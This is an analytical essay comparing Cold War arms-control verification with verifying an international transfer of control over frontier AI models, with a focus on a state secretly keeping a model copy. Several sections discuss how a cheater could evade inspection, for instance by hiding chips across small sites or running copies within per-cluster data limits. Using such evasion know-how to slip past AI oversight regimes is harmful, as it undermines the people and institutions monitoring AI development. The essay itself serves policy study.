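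A holder that keeps one copy of a model can make as many more as its computers can run, whereas a country with one hidden bomb needs more plutonium to make a second. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them could hold a one-terabyte model with some room to spare. A holder with 10,000 hidden H100s could run about 600 copies at once. Bollfrass's point about small numbers is therefore weaker for AI, though the holder still needs the chips.

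Finally, the loss may be irreversible. Nitze's definition of effective verification required the United States to find a violation early enough to deny the other side the benefit. If a retained model could help its owner build a better one or disable the receiver's defences, the receiver might discover the cheating too late to respond. Nobody knows whether one model could do this, but the strict position requires only that the receiver cannot rule it out.

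The receiver's expected loss is *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*, where *p* is the probability that the holder kept a model, *L* is the loss if it uses the model unopposed, and *r* is the share of that loss that a timely response would prevent. If a response would prevent 90 per cent of the loss, a 20 per cent chance that the holder cheated gives an expected loss of 0.02 *L*. If no response would help, the chance of cheating has to fall to 2 per cent for the expected loss to be the same. The Cold War standard relied on keeping *r* high. Someone who believes that *r* is close to zero can reduce the danger only by reducing *p* before the transfer.

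An irreversible loss also leaves no chance to learn from a mistake. The United States missed the SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe for two years, but it could still protest, correct its estimates and ask better questions in the next negotiation.

### How much confidence MIRI asks for

One might expect the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, to demand near certainty. Its researchers think that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would probably kill everyone if anyone built it soon. Its Technical Governance Team has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, and a member of the team has written a reply to the objection that countries would cheat.

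The reply's standard is "high confidence" that countries are following the rules, the phrase American officials used about Soviet missiles. The author expects inspectors to locate the vast majority of existing AI chips and effectively all new ones, and guesses that the chips they miss would have the computing power of 10,000 to 500,000 H100s. At 16 chips per copy, that could run about 600 to 31,000 copies of a trillion-weight model, though the chips would not necessarily all be in one country. The author hopes the number would be too small for a serious covert project and expects it to fall as chips wear out, but admits that this is hard to predict.

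MIRI's proposal is much stricter about enforcement. The author imagines governments that take the danger seriously telling a suspect country to prove that it is not doing dangerous AI development or lose the infrastructure it would need, and calls this "verification at gunpoint". The metaphysical school also wanted the Soviet Union to prove its innocence, but here the proof would only have to satisfy the other governments. In terms of the formula, MIRI accepts that *p* will not be close to zero and tries to keep *r* high by threatening a drastic response.

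MIRI also worries less about copies than supporters of the strict position do. Its agreement would let people keep running today's models on monitored chips, so having a copy of one would not by itself break the rules. MIRI's concern is that someone might build a more capable model. This tolerance depends on what existing models can do. The author warns that it would "hurt many plans" if AI systems that can do AI research on their own became widespread. Anyone who had kept such a system could use it to build a stronger model, which the agreement is meant to prevent.

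MIRI's *Summary* of its earlier research on verifying AI agreements does not set a required probability either. It describes ways to track chips, detect large training runs and test models, and warns that a well-resourced attacker could get around the security of current chips. It notes that monitoring every copy of a deployed model would be difficult, but might be possible if developers kept the weights secure in a few data centres. These controls would have to begin long before a transfer, because inspectors cannot trace copies made before the controls were in place.

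### Raise the confidence first, or refuse the transfer

Some strict receivers would agree to a transfer after better preparation. They might ask the holder to keep its best models in a few data centres for several years, record everyone who has access to the weights, and let staff tell the receiver about any copying without fear of punishment. The Baruch Plan staged its handover for similar reasons.

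Wiesner's Daedalus essay contains two ideas that could make this kind of preparation easier to accept. The first, from the lawyer Louis Sohn, is for inspectors to search only part of a country at first, choosing the areas unpredictably, and extend the search to the whole country as disarmament proceeds. A holder of AI models could similarly hand over its weaker models first and open more of its data centres at each stage. The second is to put surplus weapons in depots under international supervision, so that countries could take them back if someone else turned out to have a hidden force. An international body could keep each state's models in the same way and return them if a state was found to have kept one. Compliant states would then have some defence, although the cheater might already have used its model for months.

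If the parties insist on better verification first, they may never get to the transfer. During the test ban talks of the late 1950s, the Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin compared the American approach to arguing over how to preserve a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. Krass thought he had a point, because two sides that have already agreed to a ban have a strong reason to find the best way to verify it. A government can also use strict conditions to avoid an agreement it does not want. Gerard Smith wrote that President Nixon told him to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed a ban on missiles with multiple warheads. Smith believed Nixon must have known that Moscow was unlikely to accept.

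Other strict receivers would refuse the transfer however good the inspections were. Wiesner had met people who feared Soviet deception so much that they could not imagine a level of inspection that would reassure them, and he thought they seemed to prefer the dangers of the arms race. For AI, the argument would be that no search can rule out a file on a hidden drive, so each state should keep its own models and use them to deter the others.

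This is consistent, but anyone who argues for it also has to show that the world would be safer without the transfer. Schelling could argue this about nuclear abolition. By 2009 nuclear weapons had not been used in war for more than 63 years, and he saw no sign of a new arms race between the existing nuclear powers. He did not want to give up this "nuclear quiet" for a world in which countries might race to rearm. AI has no comparable record of stability, and the usual reason for proposing a transfer is that states are already racing. So Schelling's reasons for keeping nuclear weapons are weaker reasons for keeping national control of AI.

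### Whether distrust stays the same

Krass mainly criticized Wiesner for assuming that the two sides would distrust each other just as much at the end of disarmament as at the beginning. By Wiesner's reasoning, the growth of both arsenals after 1961 should have reduced the demand for verification, but the demand increased. Krass thought that suspicion might rise and fall with the number of weapons. He quoted the lawyer Richard Falk, who had argued in 1965 that disarmament would change how states saw each other, and that either trust would grow or disarmament "would not proceed very far". Bollfrass made much the same reply to Schelling in 2009. If they are right, a receiver that had nearly completed a transfer would have good reason to be less suspicious of the holder, and could accept a less thorough search.

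Krass was somewhat unfair to Wiesner, who expected confidence to grow and countries to need less military secrecy as they disarmed. The historical evidence is also ambiguous. Krass noted that missiles had become far more accurate and reliable, so people might have demanded more verification because the weapons were more dangerous, regardless of how trust changed.

An experiment that Krass describes also raises doubts about how quickly inspection would build trust. Students supervised two workers but could watch only one of them closely. Both workers produced the same amount, yet almost all the supervisors ended up trusting the closely watched worker less, because they suspected that this worker had worked only because of being watched. Krass used this to warn against too much inspection. The result is a problem for the strict position, because the inspections it requires might prevent trust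 from growing, but also for Krass's criticism, because a transfer under heavy inspection might leave distrust about as high as it was at the start.

The best reply from the strict position is that trust does not remove the temptation to cheat. As other states give up their models, a retained copy becomes more valuable, even to a government that likes its partners. Schelling's responsible government hides plutonium because it fears that others have done so, and a responsible government might keep a model for the same reason. A copy kept while relations were good would also pass to later governments, which might be less friendly. And trust can be mistaken. Krass's own examples include Stalin, who was so sure that Hitler would keep their non-aggression pact that he ignored obvious German preparations for an invasion.

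This reply gives the receiver a reason to save its most thorough inspections for the last models, however much trust has grown by then. It does not refute Falk, because states that never come to trust each other may well abandon a transfer halfway through.

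## The risk-tolerant position: catch what matters in time

People who take the risk-tolerant position agree with the strict side that no search can prove the holder kept nothing. Unlike the strict side, they conclude that the receiver should ask for enough verification to find the cheating that matters while there is still time to respond, then weigh the remaining risk against the risk of having no agreement. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, gives a short version of this argument in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026). He is writing about something less ambitious than a transfer of control, an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs. He accepts that neither country will ever prove to the other that it isn't cheating, and wants negotiators to "make consequential cheating detectable early enough to answer".

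### Harold Brown's double bind

In 1979, while asking the Senate to approve SALT II, Brown said that a "double bind" deterred the Soviet Union from cheating. Cheating small enough to go unnoticed would bring no military advantage and would hardly be worth the political risk, while cheating large enough to change the balance would be detected in time for the United States to act. Krass writes in his chapter for SIPRI that the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations all based their case for the SALT treaties on this idea.

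The expected harm from a violation is the harm it would do multiplied by its chance of escaping detection. Brown was in effect claiming that this expected harm stays small whatever the size of the violation. In an invented example, ten hidden missiles would do one unit of harm and have a 90 per cent chance of going unseen, while 1,000 would do 100 units of harm and have a 1 per cent chance. The expected harm is about one unit in both cases. For Brown's claim to hold, a violation's chance of staying hidden has to fall in about the same proportion as its harm rises.

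There was good evidence for the premise in the case of missiles. Thomas Milburn, a psychologist, and his research associate Kenneth Watman set it out in a paper for a mock Senate hearing in Ohio, published in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979). A new type of missile must go through research, development, testing, production and deployment. This takes at least ten years, and they thought the United States had a fair to excellent chance of noticing each stage except research. Even if the chance of noticing each of those four stages were only one in two, the chance of missing them all would be about 6 per cent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

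The multiplication assumes that the four chances are independent. But a state that can hide its test flights is probably good at hiding its factories too, so with these figures the chance of missing everything could be anywhere from 6 to 50 per cent. Milburn and Watman had some room for error, though, because they thought the real chance of detection was much better than one in two.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence was more cautious. Its *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) warned that American monitoring "cannot provide absolute certainty" and had sometimes underestimated how fast the Soviet Union was deploying weapons. One of the committee's examples involved no cheating. In SALT I, the United States accepted a higher limit on Soviet missile submarines than on its own because geography put the Soviet ones at a disadvantage. The new Soviet SS-N-8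 missile then turned out to have a longer range than expected, which reduced that disadvantage. The double bind did not protect against this because the Americans had misjudged what each submarine could do.

A receiver of AI models could make the same mistake, knowing exactly which model the holder had but underestimating what the holder could later do with a copy. Daley points out that giving a model more computing time to reason can add capabilities without a new training run.

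A retained model is also a more direct problem for the double bind. A one-terabyte file takes up the same space whether the model in it is mediocre or the best in the world, so a more dangerous copy is no easier to find. The model has also already passed through the stages that Milburn and Watman relied on, because the holder trained and tested it legally before the transfer. Afterwards, the holder only has to hide a copy. In the invented example, the harm might then be 100 units and the chance of escaping detection 90 per cent, which gives an expected harm of 90 units instead of one.

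The best reply is that a stored copy does nothing until someone runs it, and running it takes chips and electricity in proportion to the work it does. A thousand running copies are easier to notice than one, so visibility again grows with size, but only when models are in use. Small-scale use could still go unnoticed. The 16 H100 chips that could hold a trillion-weight model draw about 11 kilowatts at full load, roughly as much as four or five electric ovens. So Brown's argument works for AI only if a model running on a small number of chips cannot do decisive harm.

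### The comparison with having no agreement

Brown told the senator who disliked the word "adequately" that it would depend on the alternative offered. His answer implies that a receiver should compare what it would know and face after an imperfectly verified transfer with what it would know and face without that transfer.

General David Jones, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made this comparison for SALT II. In *SALT II and U.S. Strategic Safeguards* (1979), he argued that the United States would have to monitor Soviet forces with or without a treaty, because it needed the information to plan its own defence. The treaty barred both sides from encoding the radio signals of their missile tests if this impeded verification. Without such rules, nothing would restrict what the Soviet Union could hide. The treaty would also make the Soviet Union dismantle or convert more than 250 weapons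 systems. Jones worried about the American ability to monitor some of the limits, but he judged the risks acceptable and the treaty adequately verifiable.

Similarly, if the receiver refuses a transfer of AI control because the holder might keep one model, the holder keeps all of them and the receiver has no right to inspect the holder's data centres.

The receiver would also face a race. MIRI's proposal for a halt, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), cites experts who fear that building superintelligence too early could lead to misuse, instability between states and human extinction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that American and Chinese lawmakers both seemed to be backing away from more ambitious regulation of large-scale AI because neither government wanted to fall behind. With effective verification, each country could be more confident that the other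 would not exploit its caution.

How much residual risk a receiver should accept depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks the race is. Suppose it thinks the race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster, and that a retained model would lead to disaster half the time. Leaving aside the other dangers of a transfer, it should prefer the transfer as long as the chance that the holder kept a model is below 20 per cent. Someone else might agree completely about how good the inspections are, but put the danger of the race at 2 per cent and think a retained model would lead to disaster nine times in ten. That person would want the chance of a retained model to be below about 2 per cent.

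The strict objection is that being cheated is worse than never having agreed, because the states that complied no longer have their own models to defend themselves. Jones had a milder version of this worry, that SALT II would become a "tranquilizer" for the American people. The Joint Chiefs had endorsed SALT I on the assurance that the United States would take certain steps to protect its strategic interests, and he complained that it had not taken them. He proposed accepting the new treaty and modernising American forces within its limits. A state that had given up its frontier models could not do the same, although it could still better secure its computer networks.

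There may also be alternatives other than a race. Under the agreement Daley discusses, both countries would keep developing AI and would only warn each other of large training runs. A cheater would gain less from breaking it, because the other side would still have its own models. If such an agreement is available, a risky transfer has to be better than both the agreement and a race. But Daley thinks a leader who expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly would have no reason to join even this agreement.

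### A modest chance of being caught

A government tempted to keep a model will think about what happens if it is caught, so a much lower chance of detection than the receiver would like may be enough to deter it. Krass suggested that a 30 per cent chance might be enough for nuclear tests. Milburn and Watman's definition of adequacy required a chance of timely discovery high enough to deter a significant violation.

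Suppose a government could probably keep a copy of a model without anyone noticing. If it were caught, it could lose its seat in the international body, its access to the shared models and much of its foreign trade, and the other states might take back the models they had handed over. A government that already gets most of what it wants from the agreement would be risking a great deal for one copy.

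The holder would also have to guess how likely detection was, since it could not be sure which of its engineers would talk or what foreign intelligence services had seen. Krass thought some secrecy about monitoring adds to deterrence for this reason. Paul Warnke, the chief American negotiator of SALT II, suspected that more openness might deter better, because he thought American monitoring was better than the Soviet Union realised and that Moscow would worry more about cheating if it knew.

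The receiver doesn't need proof before it acts. The Mershon Center paper notes that no court had compulsory jurisdiction over SALT, so the United States could respond to a suspicion alone. It could ask for an explanation or threaten to drop one of its own restrictions, and the Soviet reaction would be further evidence. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported a case in which this worked. When the Soviet Union expanded its concealment of weapons, the United States pressed the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body for such complaints, and the expansion stopped. The committee still expected the Soviet Union to continue nearly all its existing concealment. Krass similarly concluded for SIPRI that verification deters significant cheating but does little to stop a state from stretching ambiguous limits.

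All this assumes that the cheater is cautious and has more to lose than to gain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes instead that the benefits of cheating may look large enough for states to spend billions of dollars to get around verification. It recommends combining several imperfect measures, so that a cheater who defeats one still has to defeat the others. But more measures may not deter a government that expects a hidden model to make it the world's leading power. The Soviet Union built the Krasnoyarsk radar for a much smaller advantage, even though satellites were bound to photograph something that large eventually.

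Deterrence also requires a response soon enough to hurt the cheater. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that if one side breaks a monitored agreement, the other can abandon it immediately, which reduces the advantage of breaking it. The paper concedes that such agreements would become unstable and dangerous if key states believed that even a short breach could be decisive. It adds that if detection were almost immediate, the cheater would have to finish within perhaps a few hours. This is reassuring about large training runs, which monitors might see as they begin, but much less so about a retained model, whose training is already over. Daley writes that detecting a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

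The threat may be weakest against a government that keeps a copy out of fear. Like Schelling's responsible government, it expects others to have kept something and does not want to be the only one with nothing. It may consider that insurance worth a modest chance of exposure. The receiver could reduce the fear by inspecting every party equally and sharing each party's results with the others, though none could be certain that the others had kept nothing.

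### The cost of asking for too much

Krass's final argument for SIPRI starts from the two purposes of verification, deterring violations and building confidence that the parties are complying. These can conflict, because a system that tries to miss nothing raises false alarms, and each one gives a suspicious government a new reason to worry.

Even precise measurements may not settle the worry. Krass illustrated this with a scheme like the Carter administration's plan to move mobile missiles among a much larger number of shelters. The owner would open some randomly chosen shelters to satellites so that the other side could check the total. If a treaty allowed 200 missiles in 4,000 shelters and the owner opened 400, an honest owner would reveal about 20 missiles on average, and an owner with 60 illegal extra missiles would reveal about 26. Chance alone typically moves the count by four or five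 either way, so a count of 23 would look normal both to someone who expected honesty and to someone who expected cheating.

Distrustful observers can also take good news as bad. During the "missile gap" scare of the late 1950s, John Kennedy and General Maxwell Taylor saw the lack of evidence of a large Soviet missile deployment as a sign that one was imminent. Katz argued that the United States had been able to count Soviet missiles only because the Soviet Union had cooperated, so nobody could tell how well American methods would work if the Soviets tried to hide them.

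Krass thought evidence of compliance builds confidence only in people willing to be convinced, which American politicians found hard to admit. Even Colby, who favoured arms control, insisted that "we should not 'trust' the Russians". *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a critique of the Carter administration, quotes a State Department document that describes trust as important to arms limitation but states five pages later that the United States does not rely on it.

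More inspection might make matters worse. In the experiment Krass described, the student supervisors ended up trusting the closely watched worker less. He also compared inspection to customs searches and airport frisking, which travellers tolerate because they accept the officers' authority or have no choice. Two rival states have no such authority over them, and inspection can leave them more hostile unless inspectors whom both sides accept do it skilfully. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty. Daley adds that more demanding standards require more access, which increases the fear of spying.

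Asking for too much verification can also prevent an agreement. Daley recalls that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. They had other disagreements too, but they never settled this one. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, and both countries went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

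Krass concluded that a standard that treats every violation as equally important creates tension that destroys it, and that verification stays workable only if it can detect militarily significant violations in time. He admitted that a change of government can undo any system. Three administrations had reported excellent compliance with SALT, but the Reagan administration rejected the treaties on the same evidence.

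Krass's evidence that distrust affects how people interpret inspection results is stronger than his evidence that inspection itself increases distrust. The supervisors watched fellow students only briefly and were comparing two workers, so we can infer little about hostile governments from the result. Krass also described experiments in which people who had cooperated before trusted each other more in later competition, and inspecting each other's bases under agreed rules is a kind of cooperation. In 1988, three years after his book, inspectors began work in the United States and the Soviet Union under the INF Treaty, and relations improved while they were there. Gorbachev's reforms probably explain more of that improvement than the inspections do, but intrusive inspection clearly did not prevent it.

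Someone who holds the strict position can also accept Krass's test and still refuse the transfer. By Wiesner's reasoning, keeping one working copy of a model might be a significant violation once the other states have given up theirs.

The test would be easier to meet if inspectors could learn what they need without seeing everything else, and some researchers now see progress on this. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, whose researchers led the 2025 report by Harack and colleagues, describes its team as "cautious optimists" about verifying AI. Some recent chips can already support credible claims about a computation without revealing the data, but only on a limited scale and for work that is not very sensitive. The team thinks a system secure enough for the most sensitive computations might take a few years of intense effort. Such tools could help a receiver notice that the holder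 is running a forbidden model on chips inspectors know about, but they would not help it find a copy on a drive or on undeclared chips.

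## Can one retained model decide the outcome?

The strict and risk-tolerant positions first differ on whether keeping one copy of a model is a significant violation. That depends on what the copy could do and what everyone else still has after the transfer.

### From a thousand weapons to one

Arms controllers have set very different thresholds for the same material. Under the production ban that Krass discussed for SIPRI, monitors could have missed a tonne of plutonium a year. That was one per cent of the American stockpile and, by his estimate, enough for at least 1,000 weapons. The proposal assumed that an addition to an arsenal matters less the larger the arsenal is. Krass added that a cheater would still have to turn the material into warheads, find missiles or aircraft to carry them and fit them into its military plans, all in secret.

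The IAEA looks for much smaller amounts, because most of the states it inspects have promised to have no nuclear weapons. Its unit is the significant quantity, which the IAEA's 2022 glossary defines as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The agency currently uses 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These values allow for material lost in making a bomb. The tonne of plutonium in Krass's example is 125 significant quantities. His figure of 1,000 weapons looks high by this measure, but even 125 bombs would transform the position of a country that had none.

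The IAEA's values are contested. Moore (2025), *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted that figure, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, but the agency is chronically short of money. Moore therefore calls any change politically charged, and warns that a state might be able to divert enough for a weapon without crossing the current threshold.

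If every state kept its own frontier models, one more copy would matter even less than Krass's one per cent, because each state could already make as many copies as it liked. But after a control transfer, the holder is supposed to have no frontier models, much as most states are supposed to have no nuclear weapons, so the IAEA's threshold of a single weapon is a better guide than Krass's figure.

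A single retained model is still an imperfect threshold, because the harm it can do also depends on the holder's chips. A sensible threshold would have to combine the two, for example a frontier model plus enough chips to run 100 copies. For a model with a trillion weights, that would be about 1,600 Nvidia H100 chips. A receiver that chose such a number would face Moore's problem, because a lower threshold requires more inspections, which someone has to pay for.

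### What a copy could do at once

A retained model is already finished, and some of its abilities, most clearly breaking into computers, are useful on the first day. A country with hidden plutonium, by contrast, has to build a bomb before it can threaten anyone.

When programmers repair a security flaw in a web browser, they often publish the repaired code before the update reaches users. An attacker who reads the repair can work out the flaw and attack people who still have the old version. This used to take considerable skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, reported that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had done it for six releases of Firefox. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim.

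GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, is not the strongest model at this kind of work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen since it began testing. A holder that kept a model of that strength could start attacking networks the day after the handover, with a few engineers and a small number of chips.

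The receiver would have the same model, though, and could use it to find flaws in its own software first. Defense is harder in one respect, because defenders have to install every repair on every machine while an attacker needs only one gap. But the holder could have attacked networks before the transfer, when it had all its models. Keeping a copy only preserves this ability, although states that have given up their own models are less protected against such attacks.

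Running a copy also takes little infrastructure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, proposes that inspectors sharply restrict the flow of data in and out of each group of 128 chips. Under this limit, the chips could still run a model and send out its text, but they could not efficiently join with other groups to train a new one, because training requires chips to exchange far more data. By the earlier estimate of 16 H100s for a trillion-weight model, 128 chips could run eight copies.

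The same reasoning applies to hidden chips. The holder could spread them over many small sites and run copies of the model at each, and the sites would barely need to communicate. Training a stronger model this way is much harder, but Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods of distributed training could let several sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, carry out a large training run together.

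Training also takes people. In MIRI's reply on covert projects, the author estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and repeats a common belief that only some hundreds of them are critical to frontier development. The author guesses that if the best 500 stopped work, algorithms would progress at about a third of the current speed. A secret project would want some of those people, and inspectors could notice if they went missing. The author calls these figures gut estimates. They also assume that humans still do most of the research, which a retained model might change.

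### Whether a copy could build its successor

The worst case for the receiver is a copy that helps its owner build a better model, which then helps to build an even better one. AI companies already use their models for part of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's engineers went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a summary of Anthropic's figures, reports that the company's model Claude now writes 80 per cent of its code, up from less than 5 per cent before the preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Code output per person had reached about eight times its earlier level by 2026.

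Eight times as much code doesn't mean that AI improves eight times as fast, because much of the work of building a model is deciding what to try and waiting for experiments to finish. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how much AI's help speeds up AI research and whether the process could become self-sustaining.

Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which rises when researchers find ways to train an equally good model with less computing. By one simple measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Two things determine whether such progress speeds up by itself. Past discoveries can make the next one easier or harder to find, and in most industries they make it harder. Better algorithms also produce more capable models, which help researchers find better algorithms.

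The economists measure each of these effects as an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1 per cent. Let *a* be the effect of existing efficiency on the pace of new discoveries, *b* the effect of efficiency on the model's capabilities, and *c* the effect of those capabilities on the pace of discovery. The total is *a* + *b* × *c*. If it is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising without added researchers or chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. If it is below 1, the growth rate falls over time.

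With invented figures of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the total is 0.92, and progress gradually slows. If the models become more useful to researchers and *c* rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the total is 1.04, and progress speeds up. A fairly small change in how much AI helps its developers could therefore make a large difference later.

The definition fits a holder that has secretly kept a model, because such a holder has a limited stock of hidden chips and cannot easily recruit. If the total is above 1, the holder's progress could in principle keep accelerating, even starting from one model and with a fixed number of chips. If the total is below 1, its progress would gradually slow.

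Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They calculate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Going by reports of how much AI helps engineers, they put the actual gain per point at about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, but they think it has been rising recently.

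None of this is firm enough for a receiver to rely on. In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They list several things that could make an acceleration fizzle out, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments, but they do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

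The shortage of computing power is the most relevant of these to a secret project. MIRI's author cites early research suggesting that researchers developed about two thirds of recent innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s. If that is right, a holder with very few chips could still do useful research. He adds that researchers must test many ideas in much larger training runs before relying on them, and those runs would need hardware that is harder to hide.

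The size of the project matters too. In a common version of the model that Cunningham and colleagues start from, the pace of discovery depends on research labour raised to some power. If that power were one half, a project with 1 per cent of the industry's researchers would make discoveries at a tenth of the industry's pace. The holder of a retained AI model would therefore start far behind an industry that was still working, even if the AI model were very good.

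### How fast a copy ages

A retained model keeps its abilities but can fall behind newer models. The closest available measure of how quickly this happens is the gap between the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, and the best open models, whose weights anyone can download. If open models catch up with today's frontier in a few months, a copy of today's best model will by then give its owner little that other people cannot get for free.

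Epoch AI measured this gap for every day from January to late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than it. On average, the open models were four months behind. The gap grew to six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the older one.

For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, scored 153.5. In April 2026, anyone could therefore download a model roughly as good as the best in the world the previous autumn.

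The gap in cyber ability seems a little longer. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, performed about as well as a closed model from February on narrow tasks and one from the previous November on longer tasks. It was therefore four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. In October, Epoch AI put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber work when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. These findings are compatible because a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when the best models improve as suddenly as they did in April.

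Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be longer than its estimate. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests. The leading companies also do not always release their best models. The second reason is especially important in a control transfer, because a dishonest holder might most want to keep a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

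The average gap of 8 points on the index also gives a rough estimate of how much a lead of a few months would speed up research. If each point raises productivity by 9 per cent, 8 points would make AI research about twice as productive (1.09^8 ≈ 1.99). A team of 50 researchers with a newly retained frontier model might then do the work of 100 who had only the best open model. This would be useful to the holder, but far from decisive against an industry with thousands of researchers and models of its own.

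All these figures apply only while other people keep building better models. A copy hidden for five years would write the same code and find the same flaws as on the day it was hidden. It falls behind only because others improve their models and defences, so if they stopped, it would fall no further behind.

### Four cases

Whether a retained model could decide the outcome therefore depends on whether the receiver keeps advancing and on how much hardware the holder has hidden. The four cases in the table are a thought experiment that draws on the evidence above. None of the works cited has tested them, and the judgements in the last column are opinions. Krass distrusted such scenarios because they simplify a great deal and tend to leave out politics, and these cases do both.

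| After the transfer, the receiver | Hidden hardware | What the retained copy could do | Could it decide the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps advancing | Little (tens of chips) | Attack networks for some months, until newer models overtake it | Very unlikely |
| keeps advancing | Much (tens of thousands of chips) | Run hundreds of copies and work on a successor, against a receiver with better models | Possible in the first months, or if the receiver's lead is small |
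| pauses | Little (tens of chips) | Equal the best model anywhere for as long as the pause lasts, on a small scale | Unlikely at first, less so as years pass |
| pauses | Much (tens of thousands of chips) | Build a successor while nobody else does | Likely, given enough time |

In the first case, the receiver keeps advancing and the holder has only a few dozen chips. The best score on Epoch's index rose by about one point a month between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. If that continued for a year after the transfer, the receiver would be about 12 points ahead. At a compounding productivity gain of 9 per cent a point, its researchers would be almost three times as productive as people working with the retained copy. The holder could do real damage in the meantime, but its position would get worse every month.

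If the holder has tens of thousands of chips instead, it can run hundreds of copies to develop a successor. But the receiver would still have better models, more researchers and probably far more chips. Self-sustaining acceleration would not automatically help the holder, because the receiver's progress would accelerate too, and from a better starting point. The holder would have its best chance if the receiver moved slowly, for instance by testing each new model for a year before using it, while the holder tested nothing.

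If the receiver paused the development of stronger models, the retained copy would stay as good as the best model in the world. The receiver might well want a pause, since states that fear a race may set up a joint body to keep anyone from building a stronger model. With a few dozen chips, the holder could not run the copy at large scale, and some of the chips would fail over the years. But if MIRI's evidence about small experiments is right, the holder could keep finding ways to run the model with less computing power. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards were matching the frontier within a year. The whole industry was working on it then, and a handful of people in secret would take much longer.

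The most dangerous case is a paused receiver and a holder with plenty of chips. The holder doesn't need self-sustaining acceleration, because any progress at all puts it ahead. In the earlier example, a project with 1 per cent of the researchers moved at a tenth of the industry's pace, which would leave it far behind in an ordinary race. But during a ten-year pause, it would make about as many discoveries as the industry used to make in one year, ignoring any slowdown. The holder could also spend those ten years training models on its chips. By the end, it might have a model clearly better than anything the receiver had, possibly without the receiver knowing.

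A pause preserves the value of a retained copy, and the longer the pause lasts, the more a secret project can gain from the copy. This holds only if the pause covers everyone who could build better models. If companies outside the agreement kept releasing stronger open models, those models would overtake both the holder's copy and the receiver's models, and the pause would have failed for reasons unrelated to the retained copy.

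The difference between the cases is large enough to change the decision. Suppose again that the race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster. Where the receiver keeps advancing and the holder has few chips, a retained copy might lead to disaster one time in 20. The receiver should then prefer the transfer even if it were certain that the holder had cheated, since 5 per cent is less than 10. Where the receiver pauses and the holder has many chips, the copy might lead to disaster four times in five, and the receiver should refuse if it thinks the chance of cheating is above 12.5 per cent. These figures are invented, and the first example understates the risk to a receiver that keeps advancing, because it would still face some of the dangers of building stronger models.

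### Living with a pause

A receiver could respond by never pausing, but this would often defeat the purpose of the transfer. MIRI's researchers fear superintelligence whoever builds it, so in their view a receiver that raced ahead to stay safe from a hidden rival would create the danger itself. Others worry more about a hostile government than about losing control of AI, and they might think continued development under a single body was safer than a pause.

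As a middle option, the receiver could stop training stronger models but keep using the ones it has to repair software and strengthen networks. This would make the retained copy less useful for attacks and restore some of the protection that states lost when they gave up their own models, but it would not prevent the holder from building a successor.

The receiver could also try to find out how far a secret project might have got. Some critics told MIRI that governments would be "flying blind" after a halt. One suggestion is for the international authorities to run a closely supervised project, using only as many chips as they think a cheater could have hidden. If it made little progress in three years, the receiver could relax a little. If it produced a much better model, the receiver would know that the pause had become dangerous. The writer who replied for MIRI has mixed feelings about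 the idea. He sometimes sees it as ordinary security testing, and sometimes thinks the authorities would create the danger they are trying to avoid, in pursuit of a rival who may not exist.

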